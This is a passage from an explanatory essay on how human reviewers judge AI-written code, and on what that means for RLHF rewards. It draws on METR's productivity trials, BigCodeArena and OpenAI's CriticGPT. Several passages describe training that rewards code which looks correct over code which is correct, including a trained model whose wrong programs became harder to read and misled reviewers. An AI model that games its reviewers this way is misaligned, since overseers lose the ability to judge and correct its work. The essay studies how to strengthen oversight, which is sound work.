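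Respondents also relied less on test coverage as proof that an AI-written change was good enough, and gave more priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves. If they do what they say, they should catch edge cases. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written and other changes merged at about the same rate, which is hard to reconcile with more than twice as many reviewers blocking approval over doubts. The two studies covered different people, though, and a busy reviewer may not look closely enough to have doubts.

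In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues summarise, Singh and colleagues studied developers' decisions rather than relying on what they said. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, and varied the code's complexity and whether a label named a person or an AI as the author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment became harder to read without any reviewer's influence, but if the reward had been reviewers' approval, complexity might have increased it.

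### Felt speed and measured speed

Users can also misjudge whether a tool is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI on each task.

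Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

Those tools are long out of date, and a second trial by METR (2026) gave different results. With late-2025 tools, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The true benefit was probably greater, because some developers declined to join a study that might forbid them to use AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

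METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

The trial shows that experienced people can think a tool saves them time when it slows them down, even after weeks of using it. If they had rated the tool on time saved, it would have received a positive reward even though it made them slower. These results don't measure whether the code was correct.

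### From a reviewer's habit to a reward

If reviewers try only ordinary input, RLHF doesn't reward handling edge cases, but even occasional testing changes that. Suppose a base policy is equally likely to write a careful version, which handles an edge case, or a careless one, which doesn't, and reviewers approve any version they don't see fail. If one reviewer in ten tries the edge case, the careful version's approval rate is ten percentage points higher, and at an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 5$ its share rises to 62%. If half of them try it, its share rises to 92%.

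If the careful version looks fussier and loses five percentage points of approval for it, its share falls to 44% when no reviewer tests edge cases. Training would favour the careful version only if more than 5% of reviewers tried the unusual input. Wen and colleagues' reviewers wrote only a few simple tests per program, so for many edge cases the true proportion may be below 5%.

Approvals given without reading slow the improvement from training, but do not by themselves make buggy code more likely to be approved than correct code. Suppose attentive reviewers approve 90% of correct programs and 50% of buggy ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. If half of all reviewers approve everything unread, the rates become 95% and 75%, and the gap shrinks to 20 points. If half the programs are correct before training, the same training then raises that share to 73% instead of 88%.

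Human reviews would reward work that looks correct over work that is correct if reviewers tended to approve the kinds of change that are most often wrong. A long, tangled change takes the most effort to read, so a tired reviewer may be most tempted to approve it unread. The reward would then favour long, tangled changes. A reviewer who rejects code that is too complicated to follow would instead push the model towards readable code. Singh and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers often approve complex code when it is wrong.

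The companies in these studies have not said that they train models on these approvals, so the consequences of these habits for training are hypothetical. Cursor does train on users' reactions, which depend on what those users happen to try.

### Running the code before voting

Showing reviewers what code does gives them more evidence for judging it. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where users give a programming task to two unnamed models and see both programs running side by side. Users can click through the results and edit the code before they vote. The site shows the results only when both are ready, so that users don't favour a model for being faster. Over five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had at least two turns, included code that was run, and ended in a vote.

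Running a program reveals problems that may not be obvious from the code, such as a blank page or a button that does nothing. But of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. One user asked for an event planner, chose a date and time, typed in a placeholder name and checked that the form accepted it, then asked for more emojis and brighter colours. This check would catch a form that didn't work, but it wouldn't show what happens when two events overlap or someone enters a date in the past.

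Two experts re-examined 470 of the comparisons to check the public's votes. They had to run every program and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One expert agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The experts therefore agreed with the public about as often as they agreed with each other. But neither expert had a test suite or a list of known bugs, so both they and the original voter could have missed a fault that never appeared on screen.

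The site had no comparison group of people who voted without running the code, so its data do not show how much running it improved voters' judgement. Zhuo and colleagues made that comparison with AI judges. The table shows how often four of their 15 judges agreed with the human voters, who could prefer either program or neither.

| AI judge | Code only | Code and its results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
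| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved. The researchers suggest that the two that got worse could not reliably process the added screenshots and logs. The human voters had also seen the programs run, so a judge that sees the same colourful page can predict their votes more easily without necessarily getting better at spotting errors in the code.

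### A model that points out bugs

Reviewers may also do better if something shows them where to look. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least some of the time. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

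In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code made this check, shown here in simplified form:

```python
if not path.startswith('/safedir'):
    raise FileAccessError()
```

The check accepts `/safedir/notes.txt` and rejects `/etc/passwords`, so a reviewer who tried those two paths would approve it. But it also accepts `/safedir-old/salaries.csv`, which is in a different folder whose name starts with `safedir`. CriticGPT caught this bug, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the request required nothing more.

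CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They also preferred critiques written by a contractor with CriticGPT's help to those written by a contractor alone in 60% of comparisons. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural ones, so results on them don't carry over exactly to ordinary code. The sample of natural bugs was biased toward ones that were easier to find, because the researchers used only bugs that a person had already noticed.

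CriticGPT's main drawback was false alarms. It reported nonexistent or trivial problems more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT produced fewer false alarms than the model alone but more than unaided contractors. They often deleted some of the model's comments, which kept some false alarms out of the final critique. They added their own comments less often, which suggests that bugs the model missed might stay missed.

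McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. For each program they generated 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the critique, $h$ is the number of passages in the code that it comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much each extra comment counts. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and makes two comments, while another scores 1.2 and makes six. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.8, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 3.0 to 2.6. Longer critiques find more real bugs and contain more false ones. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

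They also tried CriticGPT on answers of all kinds that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating, compared with 6% for second reviews without a critique. Part of this difference comes from selection, because CriticGPT had picked out suspicious answers. About three-quarters of its objections did not change the rating much. Still, for a company with many supposedly perfect training examples, finding a serious fault in about one of every four flagged answers could be worth the reviewers' time.

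On harder problems, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve contractors' choices. The contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, since they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

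### More time, more knowledge and better tests

Extra time alone does not seem to be enough. OpenAI's contractors missed bugs in fifty minutes, and Wen and colleagues' programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's code even though they spent slightly longer on it. Time helps a reviewer who knows what to try, but someone who has never used a library may not suspect that one of its functions treats an empty file differently, however long they look at the code.

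A concrete standard makes judgements more consistent. When contractors compared two critiques of a poor answer from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more when the researchers gave them a description of a bug that the critique should mention. Similarly, a list of unusual inputs would give a reviewer something definite to check, and checking those inputs would take less skill than thinking of them.

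Tests written by an AI model could supply such a list, but they may repeat the mistake they are meant to catch. If a model writes a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, it may also leave 1900 out of the tests, and the function will pass. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools distinguish an AI model's claims about what it checked from what a person has confirmed. A reviewer who reads the tests could then add 1900 without studying the function.

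### From better judgements to better models

Better judgements should produce a better reward, but the size of the benefit depends on how the remaining mistakes are split between correct and buggy work. Suppose a base policy's programs are 80% correct and 20% buggy. Reviewers working alone approve 95% of the correct programs and 75% of the buggy ones. With a critic's help, they approve 85% of the correct programs and 30% of the buggy ones, so they wrongly reject three times as many correct programs but catch far more buggy ones. At $\beta = 5$, training on the unaided judgements raises the share of correct programs to 92%, and training on the aided ones raises it to 98%.

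These invented figures assume that the critic raises false alarms on correct programs at random. If it always complained about functions that only read files, training would teach the model to add the ability to write to them, whether or not anyone asked for it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the training data but introduce consistent new ones.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on judgements made with CriticGPT's help, so their results concern the reviewers and not the code that a model trained this way would write. The BigCodeArena votes have the same limit, since Zhuo and colleagues used them to rank and test existing models. Kenton and colleagues did find that a critic made a trained model more accurate, but their judge was another AI model, which would not tire of false alarms or start to ignore them. McAleese and colleagues say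 that the ideal test would train one model on contractors' judgements made with a critic and another on judgements made without one, then compare the code that the two models write. They decided that this test would cost too much.
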